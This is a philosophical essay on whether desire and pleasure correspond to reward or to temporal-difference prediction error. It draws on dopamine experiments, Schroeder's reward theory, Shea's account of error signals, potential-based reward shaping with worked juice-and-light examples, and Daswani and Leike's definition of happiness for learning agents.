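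The two models differ most clearly on contingency, meaning how much a cue changes the chance of reward. Suppose juice follows a tone half the time. If juice also comes half the time without the tone, the tone doesn't change the chance of juice, even though the two are paired as often as before. *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies* (Garr, Cheng, Jeong and others, 2024) shows that dopamine in the striatum responds to such changes. A learner that only counted pairings would miss them, but a temporal-difference learner need not, because juice without the tone raises the expected reward between tones, so V rises less when the tone begins.

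A critic writing in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argues more generally that Jeong and colleagues tested only simple versions of temporal-difference learning, which were already known to fail to explain some dopamine responses. The critic says that versions with suitable parameters or small modifications can explain more, including some of Jeong and colleagues' own data. The critic also argues that ANCCR has trouble with well-known responses that temporal-difference models explain easily, and cites a 2020 experiment by the critic's own group. This is a strong reply to the claim that the data rule out prediction error. But the more freely one can modify a model, the less evidence a good fit provides for it. The critic accepts this, and asks for experiments on properties that all temporal-difference models share.

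Another rival hypothesis is that dopamine signals value, but "value" can mean two different quantities. Usypchuk and colleagues use it for the reward the animal receives, r, and their experiment tests whether stimulation adds to r. In reinforcement learning, value usually means the expected reward, V. If dopamine signals V, it indicates how much reward is on offer and so how much effort is worth making.

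The burst at the light doesn't show whether dopamine signals V or the error, because in the trained learner both are 1 at that moment. If dopamine carried V, its firing should stay high from the light until the juice, as the firing of the GABA neurons does, but in the monkey recordings it returned to its usual rate after the burst. Schultz and colleagues also derived a test with two lights in a row before the juice. After training, an error signal should rise only at the first light, while expected reward would remain high at the second. The error signal should also fall if the second light fails to appear.

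These results count against V as an account of brief bursts and dips. They are weaker evidence about slow changes in dopamine, or about its release in the striatum, where an animal might use dopamine to decide how hard to work. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the signal could both correct predictions and directly influence the choice of action. A signal can encode a prediction error and also motivate, so evidence that dopamine makes animals work harder does not refute the error account.

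Recent work has tended to support the older view, without ending the dispute. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on experiments by Campbell and colleagues, who stimulated dopamine fibres in mice instead of giving them a natural reward. Dopamine rose after the stimulation as it did after water, and the researchers could use the stimulation as the reward in a learning task. Mesa describes the finding as support for the standard model, which has come under scrutiny. The finding doesn't bear much on the sensory account, however, because dopamine could teach an animal about reward and still teach it about other things.

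### What a reward theorist can look for

The phasic dopamine signal is the best-supported candidate for the learning signal in Schroeder's reward system, and experiments from several laboratories indicate that it encodes a prediction error. So a reward theorist cannot treat dopamine as a signal that marks every reward, expected or not.

The theorist also cannot define reward as whatever contributes to the dopamine signal. If Chang and colleagues are right, an unexpected but equally good flavour contributes to it too. The definition would therefore imply that a rat given the new flavour had desired it, or had desired the change, even if the rat never preferred either flavour. A reward theorist could answer that only learning about reward counts. But the theorist must then explain, without relying on dopamine alone, what makes some of this learning reward learning.

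## The case for prediction error as the basis of desire

The simplest argument for prediction error starts from Arpaly and Schroeder's own account of reward, on which a thing is a reward because it triggers a certain kind of learning. The trained learner in the juice example gets its juice and learns nothing, so the reward input doesn't trigger learning by itself. The learner changes only when δ isn't 0, and in proportion to δ. So if a reward is whatever triggers learning, a thing is a reward when it produces a positive error, and to desire it is to be organised so that it produces one.

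Schroeder's method of using evidence about the brain to find out what desire is also seems to support prediction error, since the bursts and dips of dopamine neurons mostly follow the error. The timing fits desire too, because in a trained monkey the burst comes just as the monkey starts reaching for the lever. But the method is to find what fills the causal role of desire, and the signal that electrodes pick up most clearly may be only one stage in the process that fills it.

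The actor learns from the error alone. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, explains why the error suits it. An action should become more likely if it led to an unexpectedly good reward or to a situation with unexpectedly good prospects, and δ measures both. The actor's inclinations therefore depend only on where they started and on the errors it has received since. Someone who knows those errors can predict the actor's choices just as well without knowing the rewards behind them. If desires are what explain action, the error looks like the best candidate for desire.

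However, this argument proves too much, because it favours whatever comes last before the effect. Signals in the nerves of the arm predict the arm's movements better than anything in the brain does, but nobody concludes that wanting tea is an event in the arm. The actor's position shows that reward affects choice only through errors, which leaves open whether the reward or the error is the desire.

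### What an error represents

A desire is about something, such as tea or a win for the home team, so a signal that is the basis of desire should be about something too. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that a reward prediction error is about another representation, the learner's expectation. This makes it a metarepresentation, which philosophers usually regard as a sophisticated ability that few species have. Shea finds a simple form of it wherever brains compute reward prediction errors, which may include insect brains.

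His test is fairly strict. To pass, a signal must do more than be about another representation; the conditions under which it is correct must concern that representation's content. A 2014 post with the same title as Shea's paper, on the blog Common Currencies, illustrates the difference with a price tag. A remark that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is only about the tag's form, while a remark that the price is lower than last week is about its content.

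The prediction error represents that the reward a learner gets from an action differs from the average reward it expects, and by how much. If the learner expects 0.5 and gets 1, an error of 0.5 is correct and an error of 0.2 would misrepresent the gap. Shea adds that the error also has imperative content, namely that the learner should revise its expectation up or down in proportion to the error. A learner with a learning rate of 0.5 would therefore raise its estimate to 0.75. Shea uses Ruth Millikan's term "pushmi-pullyu" for representations like this, which have both descriptive and directive content.

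The instruction makes this account attractive to someone who wants to base desire on error. Desires call for something to happen, and a signal that only described how things are would look too much like a belief. Ward (2026) lists error signals and motor commands among the contents that neuroscientists routinely ascribe to the brain but that philosophers have neglected because they concentrate on descriptions.

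Shea considers whether the signal might have a simpler content than his reading gives it. He draws on Joëlle Proust and Peter Carruthers, who deny that a feeling of uncertainty has to be a thought about one's own thoughts. Similarly, a burst at the juice might indicate only that this juice is better than usual, which is a fact about the juice and involves no expectation. The juice example counts against this proposal. On the second trial the juice is exactly as good as on the first, so it isn't better than usual, but the error is still 0.5 because the learner's estimate has risen only halfway. The signal follows the estimate even when the estimate summarizes the past poorly.

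Another objection is that a burst of dopamine cannot represent an expectation *as* a representation, since a rat presumably has no concept of representation. Shea's test doesn't require that concept, because it concerns nonconceptual representations, which have correctness conditions even though the creature lacks the concepts we would use to state them.

In *Shannon + Friston = Content*, Figdor accepts that error signals are about something but denies that they represent it. She classes them as evaluations, which a system uses to adjust itself and which have their own purpose and standards of success. She builds on Brian Skyrms's theory of signals, which identifies a signal's content with how it changes the probabilities of states of the world, for example by raising one from 0.5 to 0.9. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that a receiver needs to know the current probabilities and gains nothing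 by also learning how much they have changed. In reinforcement learning, however, the actor is a receiver that does gain from changes, since it improves its choices using δ alone and never receives the estimate V.

Figdor's view may suit a theory of desire better than Shea's, since wanting something seems closer to evaluating than to describing. But on either view, the error is not about the thing desired, such as juice. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* points out that the actor-critic framework behind Shea's account has no component for what causes what. It has a single number for the reward to expect from a behaviour, and the error indicates that this number is inaccurate.

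The instruction has the same defect. When a monkey's expected juice fails to come, the error is −1, and the monkey fully complies with the instruction by lowering its expectation. It still has no juice, though, and a desire for juice is satisfied by getting juice. One could say that the actor receives a different instruction, something like "do that again". This is closer to a desire, but it specifies an action without specifying what the action was for.

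### Two learners with the same errors

A result from machine learning shows exactly how a prediction error differs from its object. Programmers often add extra rewards to help a learner, a practice called shaping, but this can go badly wrong. Dayan mentions a simulated bicycle that rode in tiny circles because its programmers had rewarded it for moving towards the goal and had not penalised it for moving away. It could therefore collect the same reward on every lap.

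Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to add rewards without this risk. They assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the learner's reward whenever it moves from s to s′. At γ = 1 the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero, so riding in circles earns nothing extra. They proved that whatever course of action was best before the addition is still best after it. Apart from rescaling all the rewards, no other kind of change is guaranteed to preserve the best course of action in every task.

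Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved something further, which is that such an addition does the same job as a change in the learner's starting estimates. Take one learner with reward r and estimates V. Give a second learner the extra reward, and lower its starting estimates by Φ. The second learner's error is

δ₂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

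= r + γV(s′) − V(s) + [γΦ(s′) − γΦ(s′)] + [Φ(s) − Φ(s)]

= r + γV(s′) − V(s) = δ₁.

Since the errors are equal, both learners change their estimates by the same amount. The gap between their estimates therefore remains Φ, so their errors stay equal for as long as they have the same experiences.

In the juice example, let Φ(light) = 1 and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The first learner gets a reward of 0 at the light and 1 at the juice, as before. The second learner gets 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 at the light and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. The second learner's estimate for the light starts at −1.

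| Trial | V(light), first learner | V(light), second learner | δ at the light, both | δ at the juice, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After learning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Juice rewards one learner and the light rewards the other, but they learn identically. If each had an actor, the two actors would receive the same errors and develop the same inclinations. Wiewiora shows that learners without a separate actor would also choose alike, provided that their choices depend on differences in value between the available actions, as they do in almost all the usual methods.

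A defender of prediction error can argue from this that reward plays no role of its own in desire. Moving the reward from the juice to the light changed nothing the learner does, so it cannot have changed what the learner wants. The prediction error is the same in both cases, and it accounts for every effect that either reward has.

But we changed two things, and chose the second to cancel the first. Suppose we move the reward to the light and leave the starting estimate at 0. On the first trial, the error is then 1 at the light and 0 at the juice, the reverse of the table. So reward affects the errors whenever nothing compensates for it. Similarly, two shops can make the same profit, one with high sales and high costs and the other with low sales and low costs. Sales still affect each shop's profit, but nobody can work out the sales from the profit alone. In the same way, we can't tell from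 a complete record of a learner's errors how much of each error came from reward and how much from expectation.

So the errors don't settle the object of desire, but they constrain it more than the table suggests. If the juice fails to come, the second learner's reward at that moment must be 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the errors to stay equal. If juice arrives without any light, its reward is 1. This learner is therefore not indifferent to juice. It gets 1 in advance when the light comes on and loses it unless juice follows. A learner that valued the light at 1 and cared about nothing else would match the other two only while juice always followed the light. The first time juice was omitted, its error would be 0, whereas the other two would have an error of −1.

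Another limit is that the two learners must have exactly the same experiences. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls such conditions unrealistically strict, so engineers have reason not to treat extra rewards and altered starting estimates as interchangeable in practice. This matters less to the philosophical argument, which needs only one possible pair of learners. In the juice example, the two learners have the same experiences because the juice comes whatever they do.

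One can also accept the result without choosing between reward and error. In slides from May 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes that reward signals give a learner information about a further quantity, basic value, but do not constitute it. Basic value is whatever regulates motivation in proportion to its size. On this view, it is unsurprising if two learners who get the same information at different moments end up motivated in the same way. But the proposal gives up the claim reward theorists started with, that something in the learning signal makes juice desirable.

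### Sweetness and nutrition

Dayan thinks evolution may have used the same device. He uses this idea to explain why an animal would have both of the states that Berridge distinguishes, "liking" a food and "wanting" it. Food is worth eating mainly for its nutrients, but the gut takes a long time to assess them. By then the animal has done many other things, and it is hard to tell which of its actions was responsible. Taste provides an immediate guess at the food's nutritional value. In Dayan's model, "liking" is a potential that rises when the animal tastes something sweet and falls back when the nutrients register.

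Dayan simulated a learner that finds a morsel of food on 30 per cent of occasions and gets a digestive reward of 1 ten steps after the start. With ordinary temporal-difference learning and a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the starting point rose slowly and erratically. When Dayan added a potential of 1 that lasted from the taste until digestion, the learner found the right value much faster. There was then no error between tasting and digestion. The learned values for that interval ended at 0, like the second learner's estimate for the light, because the potential already equalled the coming reward.

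The timing of the potential affects learning. In another simulation, Dayan let the potential fade steadily after the taste, as it might if the taste system could not maintain its prediction for as long as digestion takes. The value of the starting point rose quickly, dipped for a couple of hundred trials, and then recovered. It dipped because the fading produced a run of small negative errors, which the learner passed back to the start before the later digestive reward could make up for them.

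Dayan also simulated three flavours whose taste and nutrition need not match.

| Flavour | Sweetness (potential) | Nutrition (reward) | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | rises slowly to a high level |
| Sweet but not nutritious | 2 | 0 | rises fast, then falls to 0 |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | rises fast and stays |

To Dayan's knowledge, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so the table gives predictions. He cites some supporting evidence from Tellez and colleagues, who found that sucralose, a sweetener with no nutritional value, released as much dopamine as real sugar in the ventral striatum, though not in the dorsal striatum. This would be expected if sweetness contributes to the error before the gut has detected anything. But Dayan regards dopamine's exact role in "liking" and "wanting" as unsettled.

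The sweet but useless flavour is a biological version of the light. Early on, its taste produces a large positive error, and the animal comes to seek it out. Dayan compares "liking" to a loan, and here the nutrients that would repay it never arrive. These errors fit both the view that equates desire with error, on which the animal wants the flavour at first and later stops, and the view that counts only the digestive reward, on which it never wanted the flavour for its own sake.

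Dayan's treatment suggests how to choose between such descriptions. He notes that a learner could do without the potential if it began life with suitably high estimates for sweet things. He calls this technically correct but rejects it as an account of animals, because it would merge taste processing with the mechanism of conditioning, and the two are separate in the brain. So there can be a fact about whether sweetness enters as something like reward or as an inborn expectation, and anatomists could discover it even though a record of errors would not show it.

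A more radical version of the model has no reward input. In this version r is always 0, and evolution has given animals an estimate of something like their own expected lifetime, which depends on their nutrition, hydration and so on. Changes in that estimate contribute to the error in place of reward. These changes must themselves act as a reward input, so this version does not support the view that reward is idle, although it seems to be the purest case for it. If the changes were mere shaping, then by the result of Ng, Harada and Russell, whatever was best without them would still be best with them. With r always 0, every course of action is equally good without them, so eating would be no better than starving. For the estimate to make an animal prefer eating, its rises and falls must not all cancel out, and they must do what r did.

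### Predicted juice, milder shocks and the light

The first problem with identifying desire with prediction error is that people still want pleasures that have become routine. On this view, a creature wants whatever is producing a positive error in it. Suppose a woman's friend visits every Sunday, and by now she fully expects him. His arrival produces no error, so the view implies that she no longer wants him to come. It also implies that the more reliably people get what they want, the less they want it. But the woman's disappointment when her friend misses a Sunday shows that she wanted him to come all along.

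Relief causes the opposite mistake. Imagine a rat that has learned to expect a shock worth −5 after a warning tone, and this time gets a shock worth only −2. With nothing further to come, the error is

δ = −2 + 0 − (−5) = +3.

This is a larger positive error than the juice produced, but the rat doesn't want a shock. At most it prefers this shock to the one it expected. Arpaly and Schroeder might reply that aversions belong to a separate punishment system, so the reward system produces no positive signal. But the same problem arises with rewards. A child who expects five sweets and gets two has an error of −3, but he has not come to dislike sweets.

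The light is the hardest case, because the error does occur there and its size isn't misleading. If desire is prediction error, a trained monkey has stopped wanting juice and started wanting the light. This may sometimes be the right description. Pober notes, citing Peter Railton, that a creature can come to desire a predictive cue for its own sake. But we should establish that case by case, not conclude it just because the cue predicts something good.

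### Desire as a disposition to produce errors

The obvious repair is to follow Schroeder and treat desire as a lasting state rather than a passing signal. On this view, to desire P is to have a standing disposition to produce a positive error if P comes about unexpectedly. The woman still wants her friend to visit, since a surprise visit would produce a positive error. The rat doesn't want a shock of −2, since an unexpected one would produce an error of −2. The child still likes sweets, since two unexpected sweets would produce an error of +2.

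Even with this repair, the theory counts the light as desired, because the light always comes unexpectedly and always produces an error of 1. This disposition would fade if juice stopped following the light. The error at the light would fall from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, while unannounced juice would go on producing an error of 1. But people lose desires too, so the fading doesn't show that the disposition wasn't a desire.

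To exclude the light, the defender needs a second condition, that P must produce the error without raising any expectation of later reward. The error at the light consists entirely of such an expectation, so the light no longer counts. But the first condition sets V(s) to 0 and the second sets V(s′) to 0, which reduces the equation to δ = r. The disposition that meets both conditions is the disposition to produce a reward input, so the theory has become a theory of reward.

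The argument from equal errors also no longer supports the repaired view, because it depended on treating the two learners alike on the grounds that their errors are alike. With both expectations set to 0, the light would produce an error of 1 in the second learner and 0 in the first, so on the repaired view only the second learner desires the light. The defender can no longer say that moving the reward from the juice to the light makes no difference to what a learner wants.

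Another repair can treat the two learners alike by keeping the expectations and adding up the prediction errors over a whole episode that begins and ends with no reward expected.

| Episode | First error | Second error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, then juice | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light, then no juice | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Tone predicting a shock of −5, then a shock of −2 | −5 | 3 | −2 |

These sums give sensible answers in all the difficult cases. Predicted juice still adds 1, the light adds nothing on its own, and the milder shock is still bad. The sums are also the same for both learners, so both count as wanting juice. This is probably the best version of the prediction-error view. But at γ = 1 the expectations cancel, as they did in the original juice example, and each sum equals the reward in that episode. So this repair also measures desire by reward, but over a whole episode rather than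 moment by moment.

Under both repairs, reward determines what a creature desires and how much, and prediction error only explains why some internal quantity counts as reward. Suppose a machine had a counter that went up by 1 whenever juice arrived but never contributed to any prediction error. On a reward theory, that counter would not give the machine a desire for juice.

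## Desire as reward, and pleasure as prediction error

In a passage of *Three Faces of Desire* that Pober quotes, Schroeder writes that in a creature with a desire, representations of the desired thing "will contribute to the production of reward signals". This is weaker than claiming that the desired thing produces a positive learning signal every time it comes about. Something can contribute to a total that is zero, as a monthly wage contributes to a bank balance even if all of it goes on rent. Juice that a learner has fully predicted likewise contributes to a prediction error of zero, and we can work out how much from the equation for the error.

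### How much a predicted juice contributes

Take the moment when the juice arrives. Compare the actual error with the error that would have occurred if the learner had had the same expectations but no juice had come:

[r + γV(s′) − V(s)] − [0 + γV(s′) − V(s)] = r.

The expectations appear in both brackets, so they cancel and leave only the reward. In the juice example, the result is the same at every stage of training.

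| Trial | δ with juice | δ without juice | Contribution of the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 1 |
| After learning | 0 | −1 | 1 |

After training, the prediction error is 0 if juice arrives and −1 if it doesn't. The learner no longer learns anything new from the juice, but without it would unlearn what it knows. If the strength of a desire is the size of the difference its object makes to the error, the desire for juice doesn't weaken as the learner gets better at predicting it.

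The comparison also gives sensible results for the shock and the sweets, which were problems for the view that desire is prediction error. The rat that expected a shock of −5 and got one of −2 had an error of +3. With no shock, its error would have been +5, so the milder shock contributed −2. The child who expected five sweets and got two had an error of −3. With no sweets, the error would have been −5, so the two sweets contributed +2.

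Schroeder's account of the brain also places desire before the subtraction. According to Leonard Katz, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder's intrinsic desires are representations in the cortex and the hypothalamus that can send signals to the dopamine cells. The orbitofrontal cortex helps sort what the animal perceives into rewards and punishments. Schroeder assigns the prediction of reward to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum, and the dopamine cells fire according to the difference between actual and predicted reward. Katz considers this picture well supported as a first approximation, although he doubts that all of these states should be called "desires".

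### Holding expectations fixed

We can fairly hold the expectation V(s) fixed in this comparison, even though the expectations are exactly what distinguish the error from the reward. The learner forms V(s) before the juice arrives, so the arrival comes too late to change it. Experimenters made this comparison when they withheld juice from trained monkeys.

A critic could instead compare the trained learner with one for which juice has never been a reward. That second learner never came to expect anything from the light, so its error when juice arrives is 0, just like the trained learner's. By this comparison, a predicted juice contributes nothing to the error. But the comparison changes the learner's whole history, whereas Schroeder's definition concerns what a representation of juice does in the learner as it is now. Similarly, we judge what a pillar contributes to holding up a roof by imagining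 the same building with the pillar removed, not the building the architect would have designed without it.

The expectation of later reward, V(s′), is harder to hold fixed because a reward can also give the agent information about later rewards. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) gives an example. Alice has joined the trial of a drug that causes intense pleasure for a while but harms people in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. One morning the injection gives her a rush of pleasure, and she learns from it that she is getting the drug.

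Suppose that the pleasure is worth 1, the later harm is worth −10, the chance of each injection is one half, and γ = 1. Before the injection, Alice expects half of −9, or −4.5. If the pleasure comes, her prediction error is 1 − 10 + 4.5 = −4.5. If it doesn't, her prediction error is 0 + 0 + 4.5 = 4.5. The error is therefore 9 lower when the pleasure comes. If we hold V(s′) fixed, though, the pleasure adds 1 to the error.

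The answer of +1 seems right for intrinsic desire, since Alice may well want the pleasure for its own sake and dread what it indicates. But to get this answer we have to separate two effects of one event and block one of them. That is easy in a program, where r and V(s′) are separate inputs. In a brain, we can only assume that they are separable, because Tian and colleagues found that many neurons that send input to the dopamine cells carry a mixture of reward and expectation. A group of such neurons could still carry both quantities in a form that the brain can tell apart. But the mixture does mean that nobody yet knows how to do an experiment on V(s′) "with expectations held fixed".

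### Why the light doesn't count

The verb "contribute" is too broad unless Schroeder qualifies it. A trained learner has an error of 1 when the light comes on and would otherwise have an error of 0, so the light contributes 1 to the error through V(s′), the same amount that the juice contributes through r.

To exclude cues, he holds, as Katz reports it, that a representation is an intrinsic desire only if it can go on sending reward signals independently of its continued association with representations of other things. The light fails this condition because its reward signal depends on its association with the juice, whereas the juice's doesn't depend on anything that follows it. The word "continued" matters because a desire can begin in association. A miser may first have cared about money for what it could buy, but if he would go on caring after it could buy nothing, he now wants it for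 its own sake.

It is less clear what counts as a continued association. Suppose the juice machine breaks overnight. In the morning the light still contributes 1, because the learner lowers V(light) only after seeing the light and getting no juice. If it never sees the light again, the stored value stays at 1. The condition therefore has to concern what the learner would do if it had the chance to find out that the juice had stopped, not only whether juice still follows the light. It also can't set a time limit. With a learning rate of 0.001, the light would still contribute about 0.37 after 1,000 trials without juice, but learning slowly doesn't mean wanting the light for its own sake.

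One can apply the condition by stopping the juice and checking whether the whole error signal at the light fades, or by checking whether the light enters the computation through r or through V. These tests usually give the same answer, but they give different answers for the learner with extra rewards that makes the same errors as the ordinary one. When the juice stops, that learner's error at the light fades because it learns to expect the loss of 1 that follows, while its reward at the light remains 1. It therefore wants the light for its own sake by the second test but not by the first.

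Katz's wording favours considering the whole signal. This gives the more sensible answer, since the reward at the light is offset by a negative signal every time no juice comes. But it also complicates the theory, because what a creature wants for its own sake would then depend on the sum of its rewards after its expectations have adjusted to them, rather than on the value of any single reward input.

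The condition also makes it hard to explain where new desires come from. On Katz's account of the theory, intrinsic desires produce other desires by reinforcement. In the equations, however, reinforcement changes only the critic's estimates and the actor's inclinations, not r. Whatever it creates would fade, as the light's value would, if its association with other rewards were broken. So either the new desires aren't intrinsic, or some process outside the equations turns a learned cue into a reward. Anyone who thinks the miser's love of money is intrinsic needs such a process.

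### Pleasure as a change for the better

Schroeder treats desire as an input to the prediction error, so he can use the error itself to explain pleasure. In *Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (2001), he proposed that pleasure is a form of perception. Just as sight represents shapes, pleasure represents a rise in how well one's intrinsic desires are being satisfied overall, and displeasure represents a fall. In the later book, he adds that the dopamine signal normally causes pleasure when it reaches the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain.

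Several cases that made no sense as desires make sense as feelings. The rat that gets the milder shock doesn't want it but might well feel relief. Schroeder ties aversions to anxiety and relief, as he ties desires to joy and disappointment. The woman whose friend comes every Sunday feels no thrill when he arrives on time but is disappointed when he doesn't come. Even people who desire only to do their duty should get some pleasure on this view. Pober explains that they will feel a little better whenever they see signs that they are doing it.

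If pleasure represents desire satisfaction, it is also evidence of what one wants. Schroeder credits William Lycan with an illustration of this. Someone who can't decide between two options assigns each to a side of a coin and tosses it. If she is pleased with the result, she probably wanted that option all along, and if she feels like tossing again, she probably preferred the other.

Behme raises a puzzle about this in a 2005 review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*. Schroeder holds that pleasure is always conscious, but people who feel pleased are often unaware of any desire that has been satisfied. Behme suggests an answer on Schroeder's behalf. A person who notices water around her is noticing H₂O, even if she has never heard of H₂O. In the same way, she could consciously feel something that represents her desires as better satisfied without thinking of it in those terms.

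A rise must also be measured from a baseline, and Schroeder changed his view of what that baseline is. In 2001 he had no firm hypothesis but guessed that it was "an average over the not-too-recent, not-too-distant past". By 2004, on Katz's account, it was what the creature had expected. The two baselines can give different results. Suppose a woman's desires have lately been satisfied to a level of 5 a day, and she goes to a party that she expects to bring 8 but that brings 7. This is a rise of 2 from her recent average, which should feel good, but a fall of 1 from her expectation, which should feel bad. Only the expectation baseline fits the dopamine signal. But someone in her position might well enjoy the party and also be slightly let down by it, which neither baseline predicts on its own.

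### Pleasures that come as expected

Katz complains that Schroeder doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures, which are the most obvious counterexamples to Schroeder's view. The woman who expects her friend on Sunday may enjoy the whole afternoon with him. A defender could reply that she doesn't expect everything about the visit, such as his jokes. That may be true of the visit, but people also enjoy songs they know by heart.

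Katz also mentions being in a pleasantly relaxed mood, which may last for hours without anything getting better. Suppose that a contented person receives a reward of 1 at every moment and that γ is 0.9. The correct estimate of all the reward to come is then 10, and the error at each moment is

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0.

The person would have a steady positive error only if they kept underestimating, moment after moment, how pleasant the afternoon will be. The 2001 baseline helps a little, because an expected treat can still be better than one's average week and so should please. But a long spell of contentment raises the average, and should stop feeling pleasant once the average matches it.

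In a 2014 paper on whether artificial reinforcement learners matter morally, Brian Tomasik concluded that pleasure comes from the reward itself, r. After training, the dopamine burst comes at the cue, but he thinks we know from experience that most of the pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it, not from predicting it. Introspection is imprecise here, because few of us eat meals as predictable as the monkeys' juice. But according to Katz, some leading neuroscientists, including Berridge, also sometimes place pleasure mostly before the reinforcement signal in the causal chain, whereas Schroeder places it after.

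Schroeder can't concede this and keep the rest of his theory unchanged. If the reward input were pleasure, a creature organised so that juice produces a reward input would be disposed to take pleasure in juice. The reward theory would then be very close to the pleasure theory it was supposed to replace. To distinguish the two, he would have to rely on cases such as the addicts' small doses of morphine, which are not conclusive. So the theory of desire depends on the theory of pleasure more than it first appears to.

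Katz also objects that the dopamine signal responds both to unpredicted reward now and to newly predicted reward later, though only reward now satisfies a desire. If pleasure represents desires as being satisfied better than expected, then the monkey's pleasure at the light is an illusion, and the real satisfaction a moment later brings no pleasure. Schroeder already treats pleasure in imagining or remembering something as a misrepresentation, but it is harder to accept that people misrepresent their situation whenever they are pleased to hear good news.

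The best repair is to let pleasure represent a rise in the creature's estimate of all its desire satisfaction, present and future. The pleasure at the light is then accurate. Daswani and Leike split the error into two parts that match these two kinds of satisfaction:

δ = (r − E[r]) + γ(V(s′) − E[V(s′)]),

where E marks what the learner expected a moment earlier. They call the first bracket the payout and the second the good news. In one of their examples, Mary gets a free drink on a budget flight and, as she begins to drink it, hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a positive payout, but the news is so bad that her total error is negative, and they conclude that she is unhappy. That is surely right about Mary. It is less clear that the drink stops tasting good, as it would have to if her pleasure were a single number calculated from both.

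The repair doesn't address Katz's other findings that the signal responds to novelty and uncertainty, and that 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant things such as pain, at least while the animal seems to have some chance of controlling them. He thinks the signal represents increased opportunity or challenge, not a net gain in what one ultimately wants. A defender of Schroeder could say that only some dopamine neurons cause pleasure, but would then need to identify them independently.

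Katz also doubts that the perigenual cortex is the seat of pleasure. He couldn't find this claim in the works that Schroeder cites for it. A 2003 study of people with damage to the orbitofrontal and cingulate cortex found that their feelings were unstable, sometimes with more positive and more negative emotion than before. Schroeder's account suggests that they would lose feeling instead. This objection is the least damaging to the philosophical view, because pleasure could represent the same thing if its neural basis were somewhere else. Schroeder would, however, lose one of his arguments that pleasure has little direct influence on action.

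### Pleasure and adaptive value

Peter Carruthers agrees with Schroeder that pleasure is a representation but disagrees about what it represents. In his post on The Brains Blog, he argues that pleasure represents adaptive value, roughly how good something is for the creature's survival and reproduction. Creatures feel more or less pleasure without thinking of it as adaptive value, and they use the information it carries about adaptive value to make decisions and learn what is worth pursuing.

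Carruthers's view allows for expected pleasures. A meal can be as nourishing as expected and still have a high value, so it can please without exceeding a baseline. Contentment can also last as long as things remain good. Pleasure on his view is therefore more like a reward input than a prediction error, though he doesn't put it in those terms.

Carruthers also attacks theories that explain pleasure by desire. Many philosophers hold that a pleasure is an experience one wants to have or to continue. He objects that it is unclear how anyone could desire what she knows she already has, and that people who take pleasure in finishing an onerous task rarely want to go on finishing it or to start another. These are good objections to that theory, but they don't apply to Schroeder's. On Schroeder's view, the pleasure represents the satisfaction of a desire that the task be done, and it can do so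 without the person wanting the pleasure to last.

Carruthers's other argument does apply to Schroeder. He claims that pleasure should explain desire, not the other way around, because to desire something is to represent it as pleasant. When people decide what to do, they imagine an option, and brain networks that assess value respond to the imagined outcome with some pleasure or displeasure. This response becomes part of how they represent the option, producing a desire. Schroeder has to say that the pleasure is a side effect of an existing desire.

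The two theories disagree most clearly about desires that are no use to one's genes. Suppose a teacher wants a forgotten poet to regain her reputation, and then reads that critics have rediscovered the poet. On Schroeder's theory, the teacher's pleasure is accurate because something she wanted has come about. On Carruthers's theory, it is accurate only if the poet's revival has adaptive value for the teacher, and it is hard to see how it could. Carruthers could say that the pleasure misrepresents its object, or that it reflects the value of something broader, such as sharing one's tastes with other people. Schroeder's theory explains this case more simply, although Carruthers's gives a simpler account of the pleasure people take in relaxed afternoons and familiar songs.

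### Happiness as prediction error

As a compromise, Daswani and Leike identify the temporal-difference error with happiness and the reward with pleasure, setting aside whether a learning agent consciously feels either. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey, lists similar models by others, going back to 2005, that connect happiness to positive errors and unhappiness to negative ones.

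Daswani and Leike give a formal reason not to base happiness on reward. If a programmer adds 10 to every reward an agent gets, the agent's problem doesn't change, because whatever was best before is still best by the same margin. But an agent whose happiness was its reward would become much happier. The agent's prediction error, by contrast, is the same as before once the agent has adjusted to the new rewards. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its value estimates all rise by 100, so the error changes by 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0.

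This also seems to count against basing desire on reward, so a reward theorist should measure a desire by the difference that the desired thing makes to the reward input, not by the input's raw size. The learner now gets 11 with juice and 10 without it, so the juice still adds 1.

Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from Robb Rutledge and colleagues, who in 2014 reported an experiment with 18,420 people on a smartphone app. Each player started with 500 points and played 30 rounds, choosing in each round between a sure number of points and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Every two or three rounds, players answered the question "How happy are you at this moment?" on a scale from 0 to 100.

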